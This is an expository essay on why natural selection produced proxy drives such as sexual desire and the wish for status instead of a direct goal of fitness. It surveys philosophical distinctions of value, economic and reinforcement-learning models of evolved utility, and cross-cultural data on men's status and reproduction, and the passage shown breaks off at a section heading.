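# Evolved substitute goals such as status and sexual attraction, and the question of true utility

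## Fitness, drives and two ways of valuing something

Natural selection led people to want many things only because getting them used to help people leave descendants. A couple who use contraception, for example, want and enjoy sex but take care not to conceive. Biologists explain the human appetite for sex by the children it produced in earlier generations, yet the couple do not feel that sex without conception fails to serve its purpose. Much the same is true of the taste for sugar, the wish to outrank one's colleagues and the pleasure people take in admiration. Each of these is a proxy drive, an evolved motive whose object used to go together with leaving descendants and may no longer do so.

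Some writers conclude that human values are a kind of counterfeit. Others reply that the origin of a desire has no bearing on what its object is worth. Their disagreement is partly real, but it also comes from confusing what a trait did for a person's ancestors with what the person wants, or with what is worth wanting.

Natural selection requires only that organisms reproduce, that their offspring inherit their features, and that mutations occasionally alter those features. A mutation that helps its bearers to reproduce becomes more common in the next generation, and over many generations such changes accumulate into eyes, livers and appetites. Useless mutations can also spread by chance, but chance alone does not produce anything as intricate as an eye. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding essay of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) stress that selection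 builds machinery for one very specialised end, which is passing on that machinery's own design. Wild horses, for example, did not evolve saddle-shaped humps for the convenience of riders.

A heritable feature can spread by helping its bearer to have offspring, or by helping the bearer's relatives to have them, since relatives are likelier than strangers to carry the same feature. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put both routes into one quantity in 1964, inclusive fitness:

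*inclusive fitness = own offspring + the sum, over relatives, of (relatedness × extra offspring the relative has because of one's help)*

The first term excludes any offspring that an organism has because others helped it. Relatedness between full siblings is one half, so if a woman has one fewer child and this lets her sister raise three more, she loses 1 and gains 1.5. A trait that inclined her to help in this way would tend to spread even though she had fewer children. In short, fitness is an organism's expected contribution to later generations, either directly or through its relatives.

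### Why a trait exists and how it works

The question of why the couple want sex has two different answers, and the zoologist Ernst Mayr supplied the standard way of telling them apart. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has acquired, over a long history, a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays. The days had become short enough to make a warbler ready to leave. And on that day a cold air mass came through with northerly winds.

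Mayr called the bird's response to the shorter days and the cold air the *proximate* causes of the flight. The lack of winter food and the genetic disposition were the *ultimate* causes, which involve thousands of generations of selection. In the couple's case, the proximate causes include hormones, mutual attraction and a free evening. The ultimate cause is that people with an appetite for sex left more descendants than people without one. Both explanations can be true, and Mayr thought biologists had often argued needlessly because they assumed otherwise. He quoted the physiologist Loeb, who disputed the idea that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land by citing the discovery that feeding them thyroid gland makes the legs grow at any age. That discovery explains how the legs grow, but not why frogs have a developmental system that produces them.

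Two years after Mayr's paper, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen refined the scheme into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts them into two proximate and two evolutionary ones. The proximate questions are how a mechanism works and how it develops within one lifetime. The evolutionary questions are what ancestral forms the trait came from and how variations in it affected fitness. A full account of sexual desire would need to answer all four, including how desire develops at puberty and what form it took in ancestral primates.

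Nesse also notes that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" in place of "ultimate" because of the associations that "ultimate" aroused. "Ultimate cause" sounds like "what the thing is really for", which makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that the couple's real goal is a baby. Biologists still argue about how sharp the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) asked whether the dichotomy was still useful after fifty years. A rough distinction is enough for the contraception case.

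Mayr also insisted that an individual can act purposefully, because it carries a programme in its genes and nervous system, but that a historical process cannot. Natural selection therefore has no purposes for organisms to inherit. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on purpose in nature, Mayr's account does not require the warbler to have any goal, least of all fitness. This seems to go slightly beyond Mayr, who was willing to call the bird's behaviour purposive in a mechanical sense. Humans plainly do have goals, but whether reproduction has to be one of them is an open question.

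### Executing adaptations

In their 1992 essay, Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a mechanism that selection built because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction in the past. What an animal does today depends on those mechanisms and its present surroundings, and selection cannot correct that behavior as it happens. Their example is a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. The question to ask is what sort of salt preference people have and how it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, not how the salt increases Susan's fitness.

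Some of these mechanisms do seek goals, but the goals are immediate ones, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides hold that surely none of them has fitness as a goal that the mind represents. They add that a goal like having as many offspring as possible probably cannot exist in any computational system, though they acknowledge that other evolutionists disagree. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people do not have this aim by nature and that their natural drives are directed at other things. A man may still decide to father as many children as he can.

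The opposing view makes contraception look paradoxical. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, quote the biologist Austin Hughes, who held that if biology is to explain widespread behaviour at all, the explanation must lie in what that behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. A follower of Hughes would have to find some hidden reproductive advantage in the couple's use of contraception, perhaps that they have fewer but better-fed children. Sometimes there may be one. But Tooby and Cosmides point out that present conditions come too late to have shaped any organism's present design, because an organism has its genes from conception and selection acting today can only produce future adaptations. Where behaviour still promotes fitness, it does so because today's surroundings happen to resemble past ones. Tooby and Cosmides trace the opposing view to a confusion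 of levels, in which evolution works somewhat like a process with a goal and that "goal" is wrongly attributed to the organism.

The slogan about executing adaptations faces a difficulty, because a chess program also only executes instructions and yet can be said to maximise the expected value of its position. Perhaps "executing" and "maximising" describe the same thing at two levels. But the program computes a number for its position and compares it with the numbers for other positions, whereas on Tooby and Cosmides's account no mechanism in a human being computes a number for descendants. If one did, a couple who want no children would presumably feel their contraceptives as a steady loss.

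### Wanting something for itself

The couple want sex for its own sake. Philosophers usually explain that phrase with a chain of questions, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). If asked why it is good to help people in need, we might answer that it meets their needs. If asked why that is good, we might answer that it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. Whatever is at the end of such a chain has *final value*, and the things that lead to it have *instrumental value*. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value.

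Philosophers increasingly use "final" where people ordinarily say "intrinsic", largely because of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Her paper *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) separates two contrasts that others had treated as one. The first is between ends and means, and the second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from somewhere else. Langton (2007) reports her view that moral philosophy became confused by missing the difference. Korsgaard illustrates it with a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake and yet owe that goodness to its role in people's lives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accordingly tie intrinsic value to an object's internal properties and final value to its being valuable as an end. The difference matters for a drive such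 as the one for status. High rank exists only in relation to lower ranks, so it could hardly be intrinsically valuable in this strict sense, but it could still have final value.

None of this concerns ultimate causes, although the terms are easy to confuse. The appetite for sex exists because sex led to children. It does not follow that the couple value sex as a means to children, or that they once did and have forgotten. A means is something that an agent uses for an end, and natural selection is not an agent.

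A second slip is harder to avoid, because English uses nearly the same word for both things. That the couple *value* sex for its own sake is a fact of psychology, which one could establish by asking them. Whether sex is *valuable* for its own sake is another matter. To call a thing valuable, on one widely held analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to say that it is fitting to value it. Philosophers test that analysis with an evil demon who threatens a person with severe suffering unless the person values him for his own sake. Suppose the victim manages it. Somebody now values the demon as an end, and the demon is no better than he was. (The case troubles the analysis itself, because the victim had an excellent reason to comply.)

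How wide the gap is between "valued" and "valuable" depends on one's theory of value. Thomas Hobbes thought that a thing's goodness consists in somebody's desire for it, and on such a view the step from one to the other is very short. Most moral philosophers before the twentieth century took goodness to be a real property of the good thing, so for them the step needs an argument. "Valuable" is also ambiguous. Someone can accept that health is good for a villain, since it is in his interest, and still deny that the villain's health is a good thing. So an evolutionary account of why people want rank for its own sake could be entirely correct without settling whether rank is worth wanting, or for whom.

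### True and substitute utility

Economists and computer scientists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*. This is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent then scores an action by its expected utility:

*expected utility of an action = the sum, over outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome)*

If a quiet evening at home is certain to be worth 5 to an agent, and a party has an even chance of being worth 12 or nothing, the party has an expected utility of 6, so the agent goes out. Fitness could serve as a utility function in this formal sense, but so could the number of stamps in an album.

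Human beings have a utility function only in a loose sense. Nobody has such a table of numbers in their head, and Tooby and Cosmides call the economists' rational maximiser "a simple axiomatized idealization". People weigh options, and their choices are orderly enough for an observer to describe them as if they were adding up scores. But the drives behind those choices conflict, and their order of priority changes within a day. Saying that every human being has a single fixed function, survival and reproduction, would repeat the confusion of levels by treating evolution's supposed goal as the organism's own.

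Anja Heinisch ran into this problem in "A definition of wireheading", posted on the discussion forum LessWrong around 2012. Wireheading in the narrow sense means stimulating one's own reward system directly, for instance with an electrode, and she wanted a definition that would cover more cases. In her account, an agent models what its possible actions would do to the world, scores the results and performs the action with the highest score. Because computing power is scarce, agents approximate with a *substitute utility*, a measure that is easy to compute and usually rises and falls with the agent's *true utility*. The agent computes the substitute from its own model of the world, while true utility depends on the world as it is.

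A simple measure is appealing in the couple's case because they cannot work out how one evening will affect the number of their great-grandchildren. They feel pleasure immediately, and for most of human history it was a fair guide to reproductive success. Such a measure can fail because it leaves something out. The couple still feel pleasure even though they know they will not conceive. It can also fail because the agent believes something false, as when a speaker enjoys thinking that his audience admires him while they are quietly laughing at him.

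Heinisch describes two layers of substitution in human beings, in which stimulation of the pleasure centre stands in for genetic fitness and neurochemicals stand in for happiness. She presents the two side by side, but fitness and happiness are not much alike. People care about happiness and can miss it, whereas most people never think about fitness, which is what selection happened to favour. The couple using contraceptives do badly by the standard of fitness but may do very well by the standard of happiness. Whether they have obtained true utility depends on which standard defines it, and the word "true" does not settle that.

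It is also unclear why selection produced substitute goals at all, when a creature that cared directly about its descendants would seem to do better, and how a substitute comes to feel valuable in its own right. If it does feel valuable, is that value real? And can a person who has the substitute without the thing it stood for feel the difference?

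## Why natural selection rewards more than having offspring

A creature that wanted nothing except descendants would still eat, court mates and compete for rank, but only as means to having children, and it would give up any of these that stopped leading to them. We would expect it to leave more descendants than people do, since it would never use contraception. In the demographic transition, birth rates fell across whole countries as incomes rose, so people who could afford more children had fewer.

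A few economists have tried to explain why selection did not produce animals that want only descendants. Their answer, roughly, is that this goal suits only an animal that knows how its actions lead to descendants, and no animal knows that. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an agent with a complete grasp of causes and odds does best if its utility is the expected number of its descendants. Any extra liking for food or sex would only worsen its choices. To have such a grasp, an animal would need to know, for example, that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of ending in a successful birth, and how that chance varies with the partner's health and age. Mutation and selection can easily make a sexual urge a little stronger, but producing an animal born with that knowledge would be far harder.

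The same goes for food. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever degree of liking works best for reproduction, however complicated the link between carrots and children. Evolving a brain that understands vitamin A would take trial and error over far more designs. Individuals can't work it out for themselves either, because nobody lives long enough to connect particular nutrients with healthy births and then use the discovery. The whole explanation depends on the claim that likings evolve more easily than knowledge does.

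### A liking that corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels study an agent that makes a single choice, whether to accept or reject an option. The option might be food that is dangerous to reach, and success might mean living long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, and both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. To maximize its fitness, the agent should accept whenever *p* is larger than *q*.

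It cannot see either number, so it estimates each from a noisy signal, such as fresh tracks or the size of a rival guarding the carcass. Crucially, it has to use one rule for all signals, although some are more reliable than others. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that real animals have more than one rule, but their argument requires only that animals have far fewer rules than situations.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. The act of accepting is worth *y*, whatever comes of it. In the food example *y* is the pleasure of eating, and an agent with *y* = 0 eats only because it believes that eating will help it reproduce. Accepting therefore has an expected utility of *y* plus the agent's estimate of *p*, and rejecting has an expected utility equal to its estimate of *q*. If the perceived advantage is the first estimate minus the second, the agent accepts when

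*y + perceived advantage > 0*

Mutations produce agents with different values of *y*, and the agents that succeed most often take over the population. To see which value wins, consider an agent that is exactly undecided, so that its perceived advantage is −*y*. Suppose that on occasions like this accepting is really the better choice, on average. A mutant with a slightly higher *y* would accept on those occasions, behave the same on all others, and do better. If accepting is really the worse choice, a mutant with a slightly lower *y* does better. The pressure disappears only when the undecided agent is right to be undecided:

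*E(true advantage | perceived advantage = −y) = 0*

Here E(… | …) is the average true advantage over all the occasions on which the agent perceives a given advantage. (The argument assumes that options that look better are, on average, no worse.) So *y* = 0 is best only if two options that look equal to the agent really are equal on average. Being right about most things is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to meet this condition.

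One of the paper's examples shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the agent see it perfectly. Let *q* always be 1/3, while the agent's signal of *q* is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. If they happen to be equal, the perceived advantage is 0 and *p* could be anything, so it averages 1/2. More generally, when the perceived advantage is *t*, *p* averages 1/2 + *t*/2. Subtracting the true value of *q* gives

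*E(true advantage | perceived advantage = t) = 1/2 + t/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2*

When the options look equal, accepting is better by 1/6. Putting *t* = −*y* and setting the result to zero gives 1/6 − *y*/2 = 0, so *y* = 1/3. The agent does best if eating is worth a third as much to it as reproductive success.

With *y* = 0, this agent succeeds on exactly half of all occasions. With *y* = 1/3, it succeeds on about 52.5 per cent, and an agent that knew *q* would succeed on about 55.6 per cent. The liking for eating causes some new mistakes. If *p* is 0.2 and the agent guesses that *q* is 0.4, it now eats when it should have refused. But if *p* is 0.5 and it guesses that *q* is 0.7, it now correctly eats, and cases like this outweigh the new mistakes. An agent that enjoys eating for its own sake therefore leaves more descendants than an equally ill-informed agent that cares only about leaving descendants.

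For any single value of *q*, selection could instead give the agent a rule for reading signals that makes *y* = 0 the best choice. But a rule that works for one value of *q* fails for the others, and animals meet many. Estimates that are correct on average do not solve the problem either. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which both options succeed a quarter of the time and the agent's estimates of both average a quarter. Selection still favours a mild dislike of accepting, because the occasions on which the agent hesitates are not typical.

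### Close calls and average value

In this model *y*, the strength of a liking, depends on whether the agent already wants what the act leads to and understands the connection, rather than on how much the act contributed to fitness. If sex is more fun than salad, that need not be because it contributed more. An act needs no reward of its own when the agent has both that desire and that understanding. For example, someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not, on this account, also need to enjoy courtship.

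*y* does not correct for the agent's average error either. Suppose that the true advantage of an option is, on average, 0.1 plus half the perceived advantage. On a typical day, the agent perceives an advantage of 0.4 when the true one is 0.3, so it overrates the option but is still right to accept it. The agent chooses wrongly when it perceives a small disadvantage, say 0.1, and turns down an option that is actually better by 0.05. The best *y* here is 0.2, because an option that seems worse by 0.2 is actually as good as the alternative. Selection therefore favours a liking for the option even though the agent typically overrates it already.

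If we replace 0.1 and one half with any positive numbers *a* and *b*, the best *y* is *a*/*b*. A large *a* means that the option is generally valuable, so valuable acts still tend to feel good. A small *b* means that the agent's beliefs contain little information about the option, which also makes the liking stronger. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, *y* is 1, and the agent accepts the option regardless of its beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold off for a few seconds before the urge becomes too strong, presumably because hardly anyone ever had good evidence that not blinking was a good idea.

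The couple with the contraceptives are certain that they will not conceive, so their perceived advantage in offspring from having sex is zero, and a creature with *y* = 0 would be indifferent. In people *y* is well above zero, because selection adjusted it over generations in which beliefs about the consequences of sex were unreliable. The couple's belief is accurate, but their pleasure does not depend on its accuracy.

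This complicates the idea that substitute utility is an easily computed approximation to true utility, at least if true utility is fitness. An approximation should give high scores to whatever contributes most to fitness. But a liking that corrects mistakes is strong where our ancestors judged close calls badly, so a strong desire is only weak evidence that its object mattered greatly for reproduction.

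### The steak on the table

People's desires also depend on things that have no effect on fitness. Cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the coffee table than in the pantry, and a salad is less appealing when you can smell a steak grilling. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by extending the model to two situations, one where the agent must hunt for a steak and one where the steak is in front of it.

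In their example, rejecting the steak leads to success half the time. Hunting for a steak and eating it succeeds with a probability between 1/8 and 1, and eating one that is already there succeeds with a probability between 3/8 and 3/4. The average probability is the same for both. But hunts vary more, so an agent that thinks a hunt is a bad idea is quite often right and should be fairly free to act on that opinion. It has less reason to trust its opinion that a steak at hand is not worth eating. The best push towards accepting is therefore 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand. If a steak has to taste equally good in both situations, selection can still produce the difference by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. Eating is then worth 1/8 and leaving the visible steak is worth −1/4.

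A creature like this has problems of self-control. It may be better off avoiding the steakhouse even when it is certain that it would order the diet plate, because sitting near a steak and not eating it hurts. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such inner conflict would have been useful even in the environment where it evolved, so it is not just a leftover from that environment. They apply the idea to sex and status in a footnote. A person deciding whether to court someone or invest in social standing can rely on reasonably good beliefs about other people. But in the heat of the moment, people have poor beliefs about the value of a particular sexual opportunity, so the urge has more influence on what they do.

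### Ancestral and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, approach the puzzle as what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner who hires a manager, wants some result and has to rely on an agent who knows things the principal does not. In their model, the principal is natural selection, which they call Nature, and the agent is the individual. They intend this as a metaphor for the long-run outcome of trial and error. Nature's information, *s*, covers whatever stayed constant long enough for selection to shape people around it, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual's information, *t*, is local, such as where the prey is this morning and how strong it looks.

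They compare four arrangements, according to whether the individual knows *s* and whether the utility function can vary with *t*:

| | Utility varies with local information | Utility does not vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual knows *s*** | Wanting only offspring works | Wanting only offspring works |
| **Individual does not know *s*** | An automaton with a fixed response to every circumstance works | Utility has to include liking for actions |

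The top row does not describe human beings. A woman is not born knowing that her children will do better if their father's immune system is compatible with hers, but men with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good to her, so she does not need to know. Rayo and Robson reject the automaton because people keep drawing conclusions from what they observe and changing their behaviour, and because the list of fixed responses would be immense. They concede that utility responds to circumstances to some extent, as when a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is hot.

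For the remaining case, they prove a stronger result than Samuelson and Swinkels do. Some utility function, made up of fitness plus a term for the action itself, leads the individual to exactly the same choice as someone who knew both *s* and *t*. This holds under certain conditions, mainly that higher signals indicate a higher state of the world and that a higher state makes more of each action worthwhile.

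Their simplest example can be put in terms of storing food. An individual chooses an amount *x* to store for the winter. Some amount would be ideal, and fitness falls with the square of the distance between *x* and that ideal. Both *s* and *t* are noisy estimates of it. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, and λ is the precision of *s* as a share of the total:

*λ = (1 / variance of s) / (1 / variance of s + 1 / variance of t)*

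Suppose that *s* has a variance of 1 and *t* a variance of 4. Then λ = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the best guess at the ideal amount gives *s* a weight of 0.8 and *t* a weight of 0.2. If *s* is 10 and *t* is 5, the individual ought to store 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. But he knows only *t*, and if he cared only about expected fitness he would store 5. Rayo and Robson show that he will store the right amount if he has this utility function:

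*utility = fitness − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²*

With λ = 0.8 the fraction is 4, so the individual minimises (*x* − 5)² + 4(*x* − 10)², apart from a constant that his choice does not affect. This expression equals 100 if he stores 5, 25 if he stores 10 and 20 if he stores 9, which is the minimum. Given both estimates, his expected loss of fitness is 0.8 if he stores 9 and 16.8 if he stores 5.

The individual does not know that 10 is a sensible amount. He just likes having a store of about that size and feels uneasy when it is much smaller. As far as he can tell, 5 would be best for his descendants, so by his own estimate he gives up some expected descendants for a fuller larder, though he actually has more descendants as a result.

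The strength of the liking depends on λ. If the individual's local information is perfect, the extra term disappears and he cares only about fitness. If it is worthless, he cares only about being close to *s*. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are so numerous that they pose the greater total danger. People have seldom had a good reason to approach a large carnivore, but they often have a good reason to cross a river, and which river to cross depends on local conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels make a related point about snakes and mushrooms. Suppose that a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and leaves the rest unaware of any danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but people who survive it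 learn to avoid it, so an inborn fear of the snakes is more useful.

In both models the agent still wants reproductive success, alongside food and other things. This seems to conflict with Tooby and Cosmides, who deny that any mechanism in the mind represents fitness as a goal. Rayo and Robson offer a way to reconcile the two views by noting that their formula is not unique. Fitness depends on the action and the state of the world, so one can rewrite the utility function in terms of these two alone. A creature that cares about the size of its store and the length of the winter can behave exactly like one that also cares about how many descendants it has.

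### Copying the neighbours

So far nobody in these models pays attention to anyone else. Rayo and Robson end with a sketch, under the heading of a concern with status, in which the individual can watch a neighbour. The neighbour chooses first, using *s* and his own local information. The second individual cannot see what the neighbour knows, but she can see what he does, and his choice is a clue. The best utility function for her, in the storage example, is

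*utility = fitness − k × (own choice − neighbour's choice)²*

With variances of 1 and 4 as before, *k* is 5. If the neighbour stores 9 and the second individual's own information points to 15, she stores 10. If the neighbour had stored 12, she would have stored 12.5, so the amount she stores changes by five sixths of any change in the amount he stores. Her utility function does not need a separate term for *s*, because the neighbour's choice already reflects it.

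Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn to fear them by watching another monkey react with fear. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. In the model, people and monkeys should copy others most readily where ancestral information is precise, as it presumably is for snakes.

The authors call their result a "keeping up with the Jones's" effect, and it makes one person's utility depend directly on what another person does. But it explains why people imitate others, not why they want to outrank them. Storing 3 more than the neighbour lowers the second individual's utility by the same 45 units as storing 3 less. Someone who cared about rank would enjoy having more than the neighbour and would be pleased to see the neighbour's store shrink. In his earlier survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*,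 Robson (2001) called a biological origin for the concern with status "eminently plausible" and added that nobody had yet given it a definitive treatment, which this sketch does not provide either.

### Too few births to learn from

Robson argues that an animal that wanted only offspring could not reliably learn how best to live by trying different ways of living and counting the offspring from each, because a lifetime contains too few births. If a woman spent half her fertile years in each of two valleys, she might average two children in the better valley and 1.5 in the worse one. If births come at random, she would have more children in the better valley in only about half of such lives. In the rest, she would have the same number in both or more in the worse one. Meals are much more frequent than births, so a woman who attends to how well she eats can tell the valleys apart within weeks.

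Robson's formal version is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find the better of two slot machines with unknown odds by playing them. In his model, each play gives some rate of food consumption, and each rate of consumption produces offspring at a certain rate. An individual whose utility function for consumption matches this relation can follow a simple rule of thumb and, given enough plays, reach the highest possible expected number of offspring. An individual who judges the machines by births will sometimes settle on the wrong one. Robson says the utility function substitutes the experience of a large number of individuals for that of one. His *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) adds a converse: any rule that does equally well whatever the odds must lead to the same choices as this utility function, even if the rule isn't stated in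 terms of utility.

Robson also compares utility to the scores in Deep Blue, the chess program. No program can calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so Deep Blue searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position by the pieces left and their placement. The score for a bishop might come from analyzing many complete games to see how much a bishop contributes to the chance of winning. Food and rank could have utility for the same reason, because their effects on the number of children and grandchildren are too far in the future to calculate.

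Scores are also simpler than a separate instinct for every choice. An animal choosing between pairs of 100 foods would need 4,950 instincts to cover every pair, but only 100 scores.

### Rewards for a limited learner

Computer simulations allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can decide what counts as fitness and then try different desires. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which behaviour brings the most reward. Researchers usually take the reward as given, but Singh and colleagues searched for the reward that would make the learner fittest.

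In their first experiment, the learner lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for only one step. Drinking does not itself add fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The locations of the food and water vary between lives, so each learner has to find them. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

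Many of these rewards did better than the best reward based on fitness alone, which distinguishes only between being hungry and not being hungry. Every one that did better penalized thirst. The best one scored being both hungry and thirsty 0.04 lower than being hungry alone, on a scale from −1 to 1. With much larger penalties, the learners spent so much time drinking that they did not eat enough.

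The second experiment produced something like play. Two boxes held food, which escaped unless the learner opened a closed box and ate on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry learner less when a box was half open than when both were shut, so it spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, it already knew what to do. Learners with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. Even later, they mostly waited by one box for it to close, while the playful learners moved between the boxes and ate from both.

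A longer paper by the same group, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal reward as the one with the highest expected fitness for a given learner across a given range of environments. The reward based on fitness is one of the candidates, so by definition the optimal reward can never do worse. The experiments show that it can do clearly better, and that the improvement comes from rewarding steps on the way to fitness. The improvement also depends on the learner's limits. The learning method in these simulations eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it has, so a learner that felt only hunger would learn to drink given enough time, but a dislike of thirst helps because its life is short.

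### How much the models explain

All of these models treat natural selection as an optimiser. Rayo and Robson pick the best utility function directly, and Singh and colleagues try the candidates one after another by brute force, which evolution cannot do. Samuelson and Swinkels have the best defence, because fitness in their model has a single peak as *y* varies, so a population can climb to it by small mutations that make agents like steak slightly more or less. They acknowledge that this works because the agents do not affect one another, so the best *y* for one agent is the same whatever the others want. In competition for rank, however, the benefit of striving for first place depends on how hard everyone else is striving, and selection need not lead to the utility function that would be best for the population, or even to a stable one.

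Researchers also disagree about what natural selection maximises. Rayo and Robson define fitness as the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, and Samuelson and Swinkels speak of successful descendants. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, object that individual fitness cannot explain altruism and that the economists should have used Hamilton's inclusive fitness. They are right about the biology, but the main argument still holds if "success" means a contribution to inclusive fitness, and the equation for *y* stays the same. The case for built-in likings may even be stronger, because a creature that wanted only inclusive fitness would have to estimate how each action affects its nieces and cousins and discount each effect by relatedness. The models do not account for desires directed at other people, such as love for a child or a sister.

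Korb and Brumley accept the central idea, which they call Gap Theory, that likings fill the gap between an act's real value for fitness and the agent's estimate of it. But they accuse the economists of wrongly concluding from it that likings and fitness are unrelated. Rayo and Robson do invite this reading in the abstract of their paper's later version, where they deny that the intensity of a preference is proportional to its object's contribution to fitness. However, the two can be related without being proportional, and Samuelson and Swinkels state plainly that choices with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility.

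In Korb and Brumley's simulations, the correlation between likings and fitness was about 0.012 when agents underestimated the act and about −0.012 when they overestimated it. These correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero but hardly show that likings follow fitness. Korb and Brumley also kept the two success probabilities fixed during each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, because selection can then simply reward the better act.

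Korb and Brumley suggest that feelings evolved before prediction, since an animal can act on a feeling without memory or foresight. In simulated agents that began by underestimating the act, the average liking for it reached 0.84 when likings evolved from the start and predictions only from step 150, compared with 0.40 when predictions had the head start. Robson also thinks utility is older than reasoning, partly because the brain's reward centres are in ancient structures and the frontal lobes expanded much later. If this is right, selection added some ability to calculate to creatures that already had many urges, rather than adding pleasures to a single-minded, calculating creature. The models would then explain why reasoning did not replace the urges, rather than how the urges began.

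In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen (2003) argues that Robson's scenarios leave out other evolutionary theories about how people come to choose flexibly, though he does not claim that Robson got everything wrong.

The models explain why people have proxy drives at all much better than why they have the ones they do, and this is their most serious limitation. In the simulations, thirst could become unpleasant because the programmers had included it among the things that could carry a reward. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits. That is plausible, but it uses the desire as evidence of the ignorance that would explain it, and one could do the same for almost any desire. A prediction would need independent evidence of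 what people's ancestors misjudged. For rank, this means evidence not only that high rank led to more children, but also that people's ancestors tended to undervalue it when the decision was close or had too little time to learn its value.

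## Status and sexual attraction as stand-ins for reproduction

Anthropologists cannot count the children of Pleistocene hunters, so they use more recent societies without modern medicine or widespread contraception to estimate how high rank affected reproduction. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. The studies measured men's status by size and strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included the number of wives a man had, children he fathered and children who survived.

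Men of higher status had slightly greater reproductive success, with a pooled correlation of 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.31). Squaring 0.19 gives about 0.036, so a typical measure of status accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation between men in a typical measure of reproductive success. The link between male rank and mating in other primates is far stronger. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put it at 0.80 on a transformed scale, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation. The primate data cover only mating, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the figure for men's mating success alone was no higher than 0.20.

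A weak link between rank and reproduction may still have been enough, since a small advantage can spread a heritable trait if it lasts for many generations. The more serious doubt is whether it lasted that long. Our ancestors foraged for most of human history, and many foragers are egalitarian and join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, so rank may have brought men few extra children until farming made some of them rich. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no sign of this. Their estimate of the link was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for gardeners and 0.18 for farmers. It was 0.29 for herders, but from only 15 results, and the differences were not significant. A later comparison of 90 populations, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, likewise found that inequality in reproduction hardly varies with how people get their food.

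Marriage customs made more difference. The figure for surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, was 0.30 in societies where some men had several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. High-status men's children were slightly less likely to die young in the polygynous societies (0.08) and barely less likely in the monogamous ones (0.01). Status seems to have brought men more children rather than healthier ones.

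These figures cover only men, and height and wealth tend to earn a man status but are not status themselves. More importantly, all 288 results concern having status rather than wanting it. A tall, strong man may not care about rank, and an ambitious man may get hurt pursuing it and never gain it. We can infer that gaining rank helped men reproduce, but not how men who wanted rank fared on average.

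### Wanting respect as an end

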